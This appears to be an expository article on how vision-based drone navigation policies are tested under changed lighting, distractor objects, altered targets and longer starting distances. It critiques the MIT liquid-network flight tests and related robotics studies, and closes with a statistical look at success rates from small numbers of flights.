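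The altered images lack the shadows and colours of real evening light, just as a darkened midday photograph does. Shifting the brightness changes the chair, the grass and the sky by the same amount and doesn't add a reflection to the seat.

The larger weakness is that the recorded view never responds to the network's commands. If an altered image makes the network steer left in a real flight, the chair moves to the right of the picture, and the network may then steer back. The offline test leaves out that correction, so it may exaggerate the effect of a small error, but it also leaves out compounding error, so it may understate the effect. Chahine and colleagues used only the first 40 percent of each recording because the path the network would fly diverges from the recorded one over time, making the images less and less like what the drone would see. This excludes the final approach, when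 the policy has to slow down and hold its position in front of the chair.

A small distance between the end points also doesn't show that a network steers well, because the test compares each network's output with its own output on the original images, not with the correct command. A network that always commanded the same speed, whatever its camera showed, would get a perfect score of zero.

Offline and flight tests can give very different results. The LSTM was among the more robust networks offline, but it did poorly in flight on the patio, where much more than the light had changed.

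The MIT flights in strong light are hard to interpret for other reasons. One test required the drone to follow a moving chair on a sports field in glaring sun and strong wind. The ODE-RNN, the GRU-ODE and the TCN never started following it. The ODE-RNN had followed the chair on the Urban Lawn, so the field was evidently harder for it, but the glare, the wind and the site had all changed. For another test, with several chairs in a row, the paper describes both extremely bright sunlight with glare on the chairs and a cloudy day on which the chairs had the same colours as in training. The team may have flown on more than one day, but the results cannot be attributed to either kind of light from this description.

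### Relighting a reconstructed forest

*Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes a more realistic way to vary the light during training and tests it in flight. The team scanned ten patches of forest, each about 60 metres square, and rebuilt them as simulated scenes in which a policy learned by trial and error to fly between trees.

Ordinary Gaussian splatting stores the colour the camera saw, which combines the colour of a surface with the light that fell on it. Suppose pale bark reflects 40 percent of the light that reaches it but is in shadow, where it receives a quarter of full sunlight. Its brightness in the photograph is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Dark bark that reflects 10 percent in full sun has the same brightness. If the simulated sun moves so that both trees are fully lit, the pale bark should brighten to 0.4 and the dark bark should stay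 at 0.1. An ordinary reconstruction can't make this change because it has stored the shadow as part of the bark's colour.

The relightable version calculates the colour c of each small patch as

c = ρ × Σ Lₘ · Oₘ · dₘ

Here ρ is the surface colour, the fraction of red, green and blue light that the patch reflects. The terms Lₘ describe the light from the surroundings and are the same for the whole scene. Each m stands for one of a set of smooth patterns over all directions, which together roughly map where the light comes from. The term Oₘ describes how much of this light nearby objects block, and dₘ accounts for local effects such as the direction the patch faces and the light it receives from its neighbours.

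Many combinations of light and surface colour would match the same photographs, so the team had to restrict the calculation. It used the scene's shape to work out where light was blocked. At each point of a three-dimensional grid, a computer measured the distance to the nearest surfaces along six axes and treated light as blocked where a surface was closer than a set limit. The team also estimated the light in advance. Photographs often show the sun as plain white, which hides its true strength, so a pretrained network first restored the missing range of brightness. The computer then kept the light estimate fixed while it fitted the surface colours and the remaining terms.

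Once the light is separate, the simulator can change it without moving the trees. At the start of each training episode, the team rotated the light around a vertical axis, made it stronger or weaker, and made its tint warmer or cooler. The shadows in the simulated images moved with the light, which the MIT alterations could not achieve.

The rotation changes the compass direction of the sun but not its height. A scene recorded near midday in summer therefore keeps its short shadows, even when the team adds the colours of dusk. The leaves and the ground don't change either, so the method doesn't simulate another season.

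The team compared a policy trained with relighting and one trained only under the original light. It flew each policy ten times in each of three kinds of light, at a target speed of 10 metres per second in real forest:

| Light used in training | Sunshine | Overcast | Twilight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| With relighting | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Relighting was associated with five more successes in twilight, two more in sunshine and one more under cloud. Each cell had ten flights, so chance could account for some of these differences, even the large one in twilight.

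The policy without relighting did worse in sunshine than under cloud. The team points out that strong shadows can look like obstacles. An overcast sky gives plenty of light and few hard shadows, while twilight gives the camera little light and large differences in brightness between the sky and the trees. The overall light level therefore explains only part of the difficulty.

Relighting may not explain all of the improvement. The team trained first under the original light, then added relighting in a second stage together with other random changes, including control delays, noise in the position and speed measurements, and small shifts in the camera's mounting. The paper describes the comparison policy only as trained under the original light. If that policy was trained without the other changes, they could account for some of the extra successes. The team also didn't test rotation, strength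 and tint separately, so the results don't show which of them helped in twilight.

Success rates in simulation did little to reveal the problem. The policy succeeded about 90 percent of the time in the first stage, under the original light, and slightly more often after the second. The simulated scenes in the first stage had the same light as the recordings, so they could not show whether the policy would fail at dusk. From the success rates alone, a team might have concluded that the first-stage training was good enough.

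The forest policy also had an advantage over the MIT policies in poor light. It needed the camera to avoid trees, but it received its speed and its position relative to the goal from satellite positioning and motion sensors, so it could still fly in the right direction if the picture was dark. The MIT policies could locate the chair only through the camera.

### Night flights and degrees of darkness

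Other types of sensor can reduce the problem further. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) flew a simulation-trained policy outdoors by day and at night. The drone flew 15 times in an outdoor arena and five times among trees, covering 589 metres in total at up to 4 metres per second without crashing. The policy received depth images, which record distance, so the colour of the evening light or the bark was not directly part of its input.

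These flights provide little evidence of how a colour-camera policy would perform at night. The list of flights does not show which took place after dark, so there is no separate success rate for night. The team also used LED lighting in its night tests. Light still mattered to one part of the drone, the greyscale camera that helped it estimate its own movement.

"Night" and "twilight" are also vague descriptions of test conditions. At Boston's latitude, civil twilight ends about half an hour after sunset, and outdoor light falls roughly a hundredfold in that time. Eight successes in ten flights just after sunset would therefore mean something different from eight in ten half an hour later. The forest study describes its twilight as dim but gives no measured light level, so another team would find the test hard to repeat.

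*SOUS VIDE* (Low, Adang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier indoor study, did state how far it had reduced the light. The team trained a policy in a Gaussian-splatting model of a room and then flew it in the real one. The drone had to follow a 15-second route through a gate and under a ladder, and finish facing a computer monitor. The policy used a colour camera and measurements of height, speed and orientation. The team varied the drone's thrust, weight and position in training, but the paper describes no random changes in the light.

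In normal light, all five flights succeeded. The team then reduced the light to 40 percent of its original level and left the room otherwise unchanged. Four of five flights succeeded fully, and in the fifth the drone completed the route but ended facing the wrong way. The policy had trouble distinguishing dark objects from the dim background, and near the end of the route it tended to lose sight of the black monitor.

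Below 40 percent, the policy failed consistently, drifting off course from the start. Low and colleagues do not say how many flights they made at these lower levels or exactly how dark the room was. Their summary describes the policy as robust to 60 percent changes in brightness, but they showed this only for a reduction. They did not test a room brighter than the original, where glare or overexposed images could cause other failures.

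If the team had tested only at 40 percent light, the policy would have seemed to cope well with poor light, whereas in a single test in a much darker room it would have seemed hardly able to cope with dim light at all. Either result would be correct for the level tested, but the team could not have learned from it that the limit lay close to 40 percent.

Comparing policies also requires tests at several light levels. In an invented example, policy A succeeds in 95 percent of flights in normal light, 90 percent at 40 percent of that light and 5 percent at 20 percent. Policy B succeeds in 80, 70 and 55 percent of flights at the same levels. A does better at the first two levels, but B does much better at the darkest. A team that planned to fly into the evening could pick the wrong policy if it tested only the first two.

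Daylight varies widely, so it makes sense to halve the light at each step until the policy fails. Measuring the light with a meter beside the target would let other teams repeat the test. Outdoors, researchers could fly the drone at intervals through dusk, but the colour and direction of the light would change along with its strength.

A measure of accuracy can show a decline before the success rate does. When Low and colleagues reduced the light to 40 percent, the drone lost only one full success out of five, but the share of the route it flew within 30 centimetres of its intended path fell from 96 to 64 percent.

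## Adding distractor objects and altering the target

A distractor test keeps the light and scenery the same and adds an object that the drone may fly to instead of the target. The test is meant to show which feature of the target the policy steers by. If a drone trained to reach a red camping chair flies to a red bucket instead, its policy probably responds more to colour than to shape.

### How a policy learns the wrong cue

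A policy that imitates a pilot only has to reproduce the pilot's commands, so it can use any visual cue that predicts them. If the camping chair is the only red object in the training wood, steering towards the red patch gives the same commands as steering towards the chair in every recording, and nothing in the data favours the intended rule. A shortcut is a cue, such as the red patch, that worked in training without being the target. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule and fails when conditions change.

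The policy may also rely on cues outside the target. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot arm whose policy responded to a cube's surroundings as well as the cube. Its performance dropped sharply after a mild change in the scene. A drone's policy could similarly depend on a particular tree behind the chair.

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. Quach and colleagues required the drone to turn left at a red target and right at a blue one, so colour was part of the task. In the MIT flights to a chair, a policy that responded to any red object would have learned only part of what distinguished the target.

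More flights to the same chair in the same wood would not remove the shortcut. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier*, more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation, which here would mean flights past other red objects. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a test in which a robot arm was deliberately trained on data containing such a shortcut. The team used two sets of recordings, each with one fruit (a banana or a watermelon), one camera position and one background, either with or without a yellow tablecloth, so the view alone predicted which fruit to handle. In the test, both fruits lay on the table, and the instruction named the one that had never appeared in that view. A policy that relied on the view would reach for the wrong fruit.

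### Separating colour, shape and position

Suppose a red camping chair stood on the left of the first image in every training flight. The policy could have learned to steer by its colour, its shape or its position. To tell these apart, a team can add one distractor at a time, each sharing only one of the three features with the chair in the training images. The table shows where the drone should fly under each rule:

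| The policy steers by | Target on the left, red box on the right | Target on the left, blue camping chair on the right | Blue box on the left, target on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Either object, or between them | Target | Target |
| Shape only | Target | Either object, or between them | Target |
| Position only | Target | Target | Blue box |
| Colour and shape together | Target | Target | Target |

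Each shortcut leads to failures in a different column. A real policy may combine several cues, which would make the failures less clear-cut.

A drone may fly between two objects because their effects on the steering cancel out. The rule that Chahine and colleagues used to label their artificial approaches would give a turning command of −0.5 for a red chair 50 pixels to the left and 0.5 for a red box 50 pixels to the right. A policy that averages these commands would fly the drone straight ahead until both objects leave the picture. The team should therefore record where the drone went as well as whether it succeeded, because a flight to the box, a flight between the objects and a flight ruined by a gust all count as failures.

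The design also needs flights without a distractor, to measure the normal success rate, and flights with an object that shares none of the three features, such as a blue box on the right. Any added object can cast a shadow or block part of the view, and the second set of flights measures that effect.

The team can also remove the target and leave only a red box and a blue camping chair. A policy that steers by colour should fly to the box, and one that steers by shape should fly to the chair. Neither result counts as a success, but the flights show which feature influences the policy more.

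### The extra chairs on the patio

The extra chairs on MIT's brick patio came in several sizes and colours, including red. A chair in another colour tests whether the drone will fly to any chair. A red chair shares the target's colour and much of its shape, so a flight to it would not show which of the two attracted the drone. The published success rates also combine the results for all these chairs.

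The background changed along with the distractors between the lawn and the patio, so the drop in most networks' success rates can't be attributed to the distractors alone. The experiment lacks a control on the same patio, with the target in the same place and the other chairs removed. The CfC succeeded in 27 of 40 flights with the chairs present. If it had succeeded in 28 without them, the chairs would account for one failure; if it had succeeded in 36, they would account for nine. Flights on the lawn with the same extra chairs would show whether the distractors reduce success as much against grass as against brick.

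Chahine and colleagues describe flights in which the LSTM lost the target because of another object, but they do not report how many of the LSTM's 29 failures on the patio happened this way.

The same difficulty arises in *GRaD-Nav* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of a drone that flies through gates. Its claim about new situations covers gates "at different locations with different distractors". Success is evidence that a policy can cope with both changes together, but if the drone failed, it would be unclear whether the gate's new position or the distractors were the cause.

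### Three chairs in sequence

In Chahine and colleagues' hiking test, the drone had to reach three chairs one after another. The policy steered to the first chair. A separate program used a saliency map, an image that marks the regions that most strongly activate the network's visual layers, to estimate when the drone was about 2 metres away. The program then briefly took control and raised the drone by 1.6 metres, so that the first chair left the picture and the next could come into view, before returning control to the policy. The test scored the policy and the switching program together, so a policy that steered well could still fail if its saliency map did not trigger the switch.

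The team placed a blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs that differed from the targets in material and build around the course. The CfC reached all three targets in 14 of 20 runs (70 percent), and the LSTM did so in 30 percent. The GRU-ODE and the TCN reached the first chair in fewer than 45 percent of runs and never reached the second.

The paper calls the added objects "adversarial", but in machine learning that word usually describes inputs optimised to fool a network, for example through small, calculated pixel changes. The objects on the hiking course were ordinary furniture and a bin, so the test measures how the policies cope with everyday clutter and provides no evidence about deliberate attacks.

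These objects could have been used in a design like the one in the table. The bin differed from the target in both colour and shape, the yellow chair shared only its general shape, and the red chairs shared both its general shape and its colour. But they were all on the course at once, so the success rates do not show which of them caused failures. Separate runs with each object, and some with none, would have shown this.

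Without those runs, the single-target flights on the lawn offer a rough comparison. The CfC succeeded in 90 percent of those flights. If it had the same chance at each of three chairs, and the attempts were independent, it would complete 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of hikes. The LSTM succeeded in 62.5 percent of the lawn flights, so it would complete about 24 percent of hikes. The actual rates were close, at 70 percent for the CfC and 30 percent for the LSTM. The distractors may therefore have done little further harm, although the sites and the distances between chairs may also have differed.

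The paper describes the weather as both extremely bright sunlight and cloudy, which also affects what the test shows about shortcuts. Glare can wash out a chair's colour, so the course would have been harder in the sun for a policy that steered by colour.

### Distractors in drone racing and other flights

An earlier study, *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2022), varied distractors separately from other changes, but only in simulation. The team trained a policy to fly through gates on three tracks in a simulated warehouse. It received camera images and the drone's orientation, velocity and acceleration. The team changed the brightness, hue, number of blue boxes or number of irregular objects, one at a time. The boxes resembled the gates in colour and shape. Each condition had ten flights per track, and a flight succeeded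 if the drone completed one lap without crashing.

The policy completed every lap without added objects and with ten boxes or ten irregular objects. With 60 boxes, it failed one of ten laps on one track. With 60 irregular objects, it failed four of ten laps on the figure-of-eight track but none on the other two. Halving the brightness caused two failed laps on the figure-of-eight track, and the hue changes caused none.

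The objects that looked less like gates caused more failures, possibly because a crowded scene hides parts of the gates. With ten flights per condition, chance could also explain much of the difference. The boxes matched the gates in both colour and shape, so even a large effect would not have shown which feature mattered.

Fu and colleagues also covered random patches of the training images with blocks of colour, specifically to protect the policy against distractors. The boxes and objects were new, but the policy had trained on images with similar disturbances. The drone also started within 10 centimetres of the same point on each axis, so the policy may have learned part of the route as well as how to find the gates. The team named the lack of real flights as a major limitation.

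*VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) reports real indoor flights to a named object. In its modular system, a vision-language model picks one of nine regions of the image, a depth camera supplies the distance and a planner computes the path. The team flew the drone five times each to a chair, a rubbish bin and a fire extinguisher. A sample frame from a flight to the bin also shows the other two objects. The drone succeeded in 13 of 15 flights. In the two failures, it approached the correct object but stopped more than 20 centimetres from the goal, so no flight ended at the wrong object. The team did not run comparison flights without distractors.

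In an offline replay, the same team kept the images fixed and changed only the name of the target. When asked for the chair, the model correctly chose the top-left region in 86 percent of the cases in which it chose any region. When asked for the bin, it correctly chose the centre in 90 percent. When asked for the fire extinguisher, which was absent from these images, it correctly reported no visible target 66 percent of the time and otherwise usually chose the centre, where the bin stood. The centre may therefore be a default, so the chair results are stronger evidence than the bin results that the model used the name.

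### Varying one feature at a time

An experiment with robot arms comes closest to the design in the table. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pick up an object and put it in a container, using 100 demonstrations without distractors for each of two tasks. The container stayed in place in one task and moved between trials in the other. The team then added one to three objects or containers that matched the correct one in colour, in shape or in neither. Each condition had 600 simulated trials, spread over three separately trained policies.

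With no distractors, the policy succeeded in 99.7 percent of trials on the task with the moving container. When the team added three objects of the target's colour, the policy could still move objects but often chose the wrong one. The arm picked the correct object in only 39.2 percent of trials. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8 percent of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5 percent of the time.

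For containers, shape mattered more. Adding two distractors with the same shape as the correct container left the picking rate almost unchanged, at 97.5 percent, but reduced correct placement after a successful pick and lift to 33.9 percent. A single success rate would have combined picking and placement errors, so a drone team could similarly record whether the drone turned towards the correct chair and, if it did, whether it stopped correctly.

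Colour affected picking more than shape did, but Chavan and colleagues caution that this result applies only to the objects they used. They did not fully counterbalance the features by pairing each colour with each shape equally often. If the colours differed more noticeably than the shapes, colour would seem more important than it is in general.

Without distractors, the standard policy succeeded on a real arm in 17 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on the other. With a mixture of distractors, it failed all 20 trials on each task. This confirms that distractors alone can make a trained policy fail, but the real-arm trials did not separate the effects of colour and shape.

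As a remedy, the team tested pasting artificial distractors into the training images. In simulation with mixed distractors, this alone raised success from 39.5 to 100 percent on the task with the fixed container, and from 14 to 64 percent on the other task. A version that was also given cropped pictures of the correct object and container, and trained on where to direct its attention, reached 94.5 and 88.5 percent. On the real arm, it succeeded in 13 and 12 of 20 trials. That version had more information about the target than the standard policy, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the pasted distractors.

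The number of distractors matters too. In real-robot trials in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), the success rate of ordinary behaviour cloning fell by about 14.5 percentage points per added distractor, from 75 to 30 percent. A policy trained to respond less to irrelevant changes kept a success rate between 60 and 80 percent.

The same study measured how much a policy's action changed when an object moved. For the second policy, moving a task object changed the action 6.5 to 8.4 times as much as moving a distractor, compared with 5.1 to 7.6 times for behaviour cloning. This ratio can show that a policy depends on distractors before that dependence causes a failure. A drone team could do a similar test by moving a bucket, then the chair, and comparing how much the steering command changes.

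### Turning, covering and recolouring the target

Researchers can also alter the target while keeping the surroundings the same. On the lawn, Chahine and colleagues turned the chair by 90 and by 180 degrees, and in another test they partly covered it with a black curtain hung vertically along its middle.

The paper gives most of the results as losses compared with the ordinary lawn flights. These must be proportions rather than percentage points, because the GRU-ODE "lost" 70 percent under the curtain and had started from a success rate of only 32.5 percent. The table converts the losses into approximate success rates:

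| Network | Normal chair | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 90% | 81% | close to 90% | 63% |
| NCP | 57.5% | 35% | close to 57.5% | slightly above 57.5% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| ODE-RNN | 17.5% | 11% | close to 17.5% | close to 17.5% |

The GRU-ODE managed one success across both rotation tests and about 10 percent with the curtain.

The networks' ranking depended on the alteration. At 90 degrees, the CfC lost the smallest share of its success rate, about a tenth, while the NCP and the ODE-RNN each lost about 40 percent. With the curtain, the NCP and the ODE-RNN lost the smallest shares, and the CfC lost about 30 percent. The CfC's success rate was still similar to the NCP's because it had been much higher before the alteration, and the ODE-RNN failed in more than four of five flights. The paper claims that its liquid networks largely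 outperformed the others on these tests, which fits the success rates better than the losses.

A quarter turn probably did more harm than a half turn because a chair seen from the side is narrower and shows less red fabric. From behind, its outline and area of red are closer to the front view. Because rotation changes shape and visible colour together, it cannot show which of them a policy needs.

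The curtain also reduced the visible red area, but the NCP did no worse with it, so a smaller red patch alone does not easily explain the NCP's drop at 90 degrees. The curtain could also have affected where the drone stopped. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so a half-covered chair at 1.4 metres shows as much red as a whole one at 2 metres. A policy that estimated distance from the red area would therefore stop the drone closer to the chair than usual, but still within the 2-metre limit for success.

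None of these alterations changed the chair's colour. The MIT augmentations did not vary hue either, so they never produced a blue or green version of the red chair. *ReShoot* (2026) shows how much colour variation in training can matter for a robot arm. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations with black objects failed all 40 trials of the same four tasks with objects in other colours. A second policy, also trained on computer-generated versions of the recordings with recoloured objects, succeeded in 47.5 percent. The two policies performed about equally well with black objects.

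Recolouring the training images is useful if the target could be any colour. But if colour distinguishes the target from other objects, as it did from some of the chairs on the patio, recolouring could make the policy more likely to fly to the wrong object.

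## Starting farther away and flying longer

Distance extrapolation means flying a policy from starting points farther from the target than those in its training data. A range test measures how well this works by moving the starting point back in steps. If the target is in clear view, the correct behaviour hardly changes, since the drone should still turn towards it and fly forward. But a longer approach differs from a short one in three ways:

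- The target is smaller in the image.
- The policy has to stay on course for longer, so small errors have more time to compound.
- More scenery lies between the drone and the target, and some of it may be absent from the recordings.

### How small the chair becomes

An object's width in the image, w, in pixels, is approximately

w = N × W / (2 × d × tan(θ/2))

where N is the width of the image in pixels, W is the real width of the object, d is its distance and θ is the camera's horizontal field of view. With the MIT images' width of 256 pixels, an assumed 60-degree field of view and a chair 0.9 metres wide, the chair is about 20 pixels wide at 10 metres, 10 pixels at 20 metres and 7 pixels at 30 metres. Its height shrinks in the same proportion, so at 30 metres it covers only a ninth of the area that it covers at 10.

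The assumed angle is realistic if the team used the camera without zoom. DJI, the manufacturer, lists a field of view of 63.7 degrees at the widest setting. At 10 metres, the chair would be about 18 pixels wide if that angle spans the width of the picture, or about 21 if it spans the diagonal.

Distance also helps keep the chair in the picture. If a gust pushes the drone 1 metre sideways, the chair moves about 22 pixels across the image at 10 metres but only 7 at 30 metres. Finding the chair among nearer objects is harder, because a tree trunk 30 centimetres wide and 10 metres away is as wide in the image as the chair is at 30 metres.

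### Ten flights at each distance

Chahine and colleagues ran their range test in the Training Woods, with starting points 10, 20 and 30 metres from the chair. Each network flew ten times at each distance, without further training. The table gives the successes out of ten:

| Network | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| NCP (liquid) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| LSTM | 10 | 0 | 0 |
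| ODE-RNN | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| GRU-ODE | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| TCN | printed as 5% | 0 | 0 |

The TCN's reported success rate of 5 percent cannot come from ten pass-or-fail flights, because it would mean half a success. The figure may be a misprint, or the team may have flown the TCN 20 times at that distance. The paper's discussion section also contains a small error: it describes all the conventional networks as failing at twice the training distance, but the ODE-RNN succeeded once.

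The LSTM matched both liquid networks at 10 metres but failed every flight at 20. At 30 metres, the CfC and the NCP differed by a single flight, which is too little to rank them.

The chair stood in the shade, where it was hard to pick out against brighter tarmac, sky and trees. Shade alone did not make the policies fail, because three networks succeeded in all ten flights from 10 metres. It may have mattered more at 30 metres, where a dark patch 7 pixels wide is easy to miss, and a sunlit chair might have given better results. The team also flew at only one site, in familiar woods, so they did not test how distance affected the policies on the lawn or the patio.

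The success rates suggest that most of the failed 30-metre flights went wrong in the first 10 metres. The CfC succeeded in 90 percent of flights that started 20 metres away, but in only about 20 percent of those that started 30 metres away. If a drone starting at 30 metres still had a 90 percent chance once it came within 20 metres, it must have got that far in only about 22 percent of flights, since 0.22 × 0.9 is about 0.2. If errors had built up at a steady rate per metre, the success rate would have fallen more gradually. The steep fall suggests that something about the first stretch was difficult, such as the tiny target or the scenery around it. But the calculation depends on very few flights and assumes that a drone passing the 20-metre mark does as well as one starting there.

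### Resolution or learned behaviour

A failure at 30 metres could mean that the image no longer contains enough detail to find the chair, or that the detail is there but the policy has not learned to respond to such a small target.

The CfC's nine successes at 20 metres show that the image usually contained enough information. All six networks received images of the same size, so the LSTM's failures at that distance were probably not due to resolution alone. The liquid networks' three successes at 30 metres show that the task was possible at least some of the time, but not that the image was good enough in every flight.

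Zooming in would help to separate the two explanations. DJI says the camera has 30-fold optical zoom, so the team could have used threefold zoom to make the chair about 20 pixels wide from 30 metres. If the policy then flew towards the chair, the small image would be the likely cause of the earlier failures; otherwise, the scenery or the length of the flight would be more likely.

However, threefold zoom narrows the view from 60 to about 22 degrees, so the chair leaves the picture more easily. It also triples the chair's movement across the image for any turn, which could make the policy overcorrect. A chair 6 metres away looks as large as it normally does at 2 metres, so the drone may stop too early. The team would have to zoom out gradually during the approach, or score only whether the drone turned towards the chair and came closer.

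A chair three times as large would also be 20 pixels wide at 30 metres without changing the camera's view, but the early-stopping problem would remain. The reverse test is easier to set up. A chair 30 centimetres wide, placed 10 metres away, looks as small as the normal chair at 30 metres. If the policy fails to turn towards it, a small image is enough to cause failure, even on a short flight through familiar scenery.

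Flight time should be tested separately from distance. In their real flights, Quach and colleagues rescaled the networks' commanded speeds, partly to give a person time to intervene. Reducing the speeds to a third would make an approach from 10 metres last about three times as long, with the chair at its usual size. To test the effect of the scenery, the team could leave the drone at the 30-metre starting point and move the chair to within 10 metres of it.

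### Whether 20 metres was new to the policies

Chahine and colleagues say the longer distances extend the task beyond the training data, in which the drone started roughly 10 metres from the target. That is probably true of the approaches the team extracted from the pilot's recordings. The artificial approaches could not have added more distant views either, because cropping can make a chair look nearer but not farther away.

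The uncut recordings, which the team used in the first round of training, may include views of the chair from 15 or 20 metres, filmed while the pilot was turning or searching for another target. If they do, a chair 10 pixels wide was rare in the training distribution rather than outside it.

Distant views of the chair would not necessarily have helped. If the pilot was flying toward the storage box while the chair stood in the distance, the policy would have learned from the recorded commands to fly past the chair. The recordings are public, so researchers could check how small the chair appears in them and what the pilot did at those moments.

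There is also a theoretical reason why a policy trained on short approaches might manage longer ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study policies that receive a goal as part of their input. They define horizon generalisation as greater success at distant goals after training only on nearby ones, with distance measured in travel time rather than metres.

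Their proof works by repeatedly doubling the time to the goal. Suppose a policy always acts correctly when the goal is up to 10 seconds away. A goal 20 seconds away has a waypoint halfway along the best route. If the policy takes the same action for the distant goal as for the waypoint, a property Myers and colleagues call planning invariance, it sets off correctly. Repeating the argument extends the result to 40 seconds, then 80.

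The actions needed to fly a clear path to a chair fit this pattern, because flying towards the chair also means flying towards every point on the way. But the proof assumes correct behaviour on short trips everywhere in the region, and it does not extend to completely unseen states. The MIT policies also had to find the goal in a camera image, where a distant chair looks different from a near one. So the argument shows why the drone needs no new manoeuvre at 20 metres, but not whether the policy will detect the chair.

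### The 30-second limit

It is unclear from the description of the range test whether the 30-second limit of the standard flights also applied to the longer ones. If it did, the drone had to fly faster from farther away to come within 2 metres of the chair in time. It needed to average at least 0.27 metres per second from 10 metres, 0.6 from 20 metres and 0.93 from 30 metres.

The training data did little to train the policies to speed up for a more distant chair. In the artificial approaches, the forward command was proportional to the size of the crop, so it fell as the crop shrank and the target seemed to come closer. No crop could be larger than the original photograph, which limited the forward speed in these sequences.

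Suppose a policy steers perfectly and flies at 1 metre per second until it is 10 metres from the chair, then slows in proportion to the remaining distance, reaching 0.2 metres per second at 2 metres. It would take about 16 seconds to get that close from 10 metres, 26 from 20 metres and 36 from 30 metres. With a 30-second limit, it would succeed in every flight from 20 metres and fail every flight from 30. The time limit alone could therefore produce a steep fall in success rate much like the CfC's.

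The time limit does not explain the LSTM's results, because Chahine and colleagues report that it lost the target in every attempt at 20 and 30 metres. They do not report whether the CfC also lost the target in its eight failures at 30 metres, so the time limit may have caused some of them. Increasing the limit with the starting distance would resolve this doubt, as would recording how close the drone came to the target in each failed flight.

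### Twelve chairs in a loop

A flight can also last longer because the drone has to reach several targets, each at an ordinary distance. In the MIT team's triangular loop, three chairs stood 10 metres from one another. As in the hiking test, a separate program took over briefly at each chair, but this time it turned the drone 120 degrees to the right to bring the next chair into view.

Because the turn made each new leg resemble a training flight, the loop tested whether the policy could repeat a familiar approach rather than fly a longer one. If the drone flew straight along one side and stopped 2 metres from the chair, the next chair would be about 9 metres away after the turn. With a 60-degree field of view, that chair would appear about 43 pixels from the centre of the image, within the horizontal range of 10 to 70 pixels used at the start of the artificial training sequences.

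The CfC reached 12 chairs in four laps before the team stopped the flight. Chahine and colleagues conclude that it could continue "indefinitely", but 12 successes are too few to show this. If the attempts were independent, a policy with a 90 percent chance of reaching each chair would complete 12 in a row about 28 percent of the time. On average, it would reach nine chairs before its first failure. The flight also repeated the same three legs four times, so it covered little variety in background and light.

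MIT News lists multi-step loops among the tasks on which the drones outperformed other leading systems. The paper reports loop results only for the CfC, so it doesn't compare the networks on this task.

### Following a moving chair

In the MIT team's moving-chair test, the drone followed the chair around a figure-of-eight course with six checkpoints, each 5 metres from the next. A policy's score was the number of checkpoints the drone reached. The drone could continue around the course, so the score had no upper limit. The team flew this test on both the Urban Lawn and the glaring, windy sports field.

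The CfC reached 8.8 checkpoints on average and the LSTM 5.8. Chahine and colleagues do not say which site these averages come from, but it was probably the lawn, since the liquid networks led only marginally on the sports field.

The averages cover only runs in which the drone locked on to the chair, that is, reached the first checkpoint and began to follow. The team separately reported how often each network locked on, because most networks struggled to do so at all on the sports field.

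Leaving out the other runs can flatter a network that fails early when conditions are hard. In this invented example, each network flies five runs in good light and five in glare:

| Network | Good light | Glare | Average over locked-on runs | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 checkpoints per run | 4 checkpoints per run | 7 | 7 |
| B | 9 checkpoints per run | never locks on | 9 | 4.5 |

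A does better in both kinds of light, but B has the higher average over locked-on runs because that average excludes all of B's runs in glare.

On the sports field, this effect may have worked against the CfC, which locked on more than twice as often as the LSTM or the NCP. If the additional runs in which it locked on had the worst glare or wind, they would have lowered its average, and its small lead would understate its advantage. Multiplying each network's average by its lock-on rate gives an average over all runs, counting runs without a lock-on as zero. Two networks that both average four checkpoints but lock on in 60 and 25 percent of runs would then score 2.4 and 1.

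Two other features of the scoring could affect the comparison. The team gave the drone time to react when they moved the chair, so the score depended partly on their pace. The score also had no upper limit, so one very long run could raise the average considerably. If nine runs reach five checkpoints each and a tenth reaches 40, the average is 8.5, while the median (the middle value) is still five.

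Quach and colleagues tested each policy in simulation on up to 100 targets in a row. They ran each one from ten starting arrangements and averaged all ten runs, including those that failed at the first target. The liquid policy trained on three images per second averaged 83.4 targets, and the one trained at irregular intervals averaged 56.1. The LSTM averaged 1.4, although it could reach a single target and turn correctly with some consistency. The liquid policy trained on nine images per second averaged 2.3 and sometimes failed at the first target. If two of its ten runs scored zero, leaving them out would have raised its average to about 2.9.

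## What a success rate from ten or forty flights shows

On MIT's brick patio, the CfC succeeded in 27 of 40 flights, or 67.5 percent. In another 40 flights under the same conditions, the count would probably have differed by a few, because gusts, camera noise and the exact starting position vary. The 67.5 percent is therefore an estimate of the policy's true success rate, p, which is the share of flights that would succeed over a very large number of such flights.

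The binomial model gives the probability of k successes in n flights:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flights out of n. A policy with a true success rate of 80 percent has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding in 36 or more of 40 flights. The CfC's 36 successes on the lawn are therefore compatible with a true rate of 80 percent as well as 90 percent.

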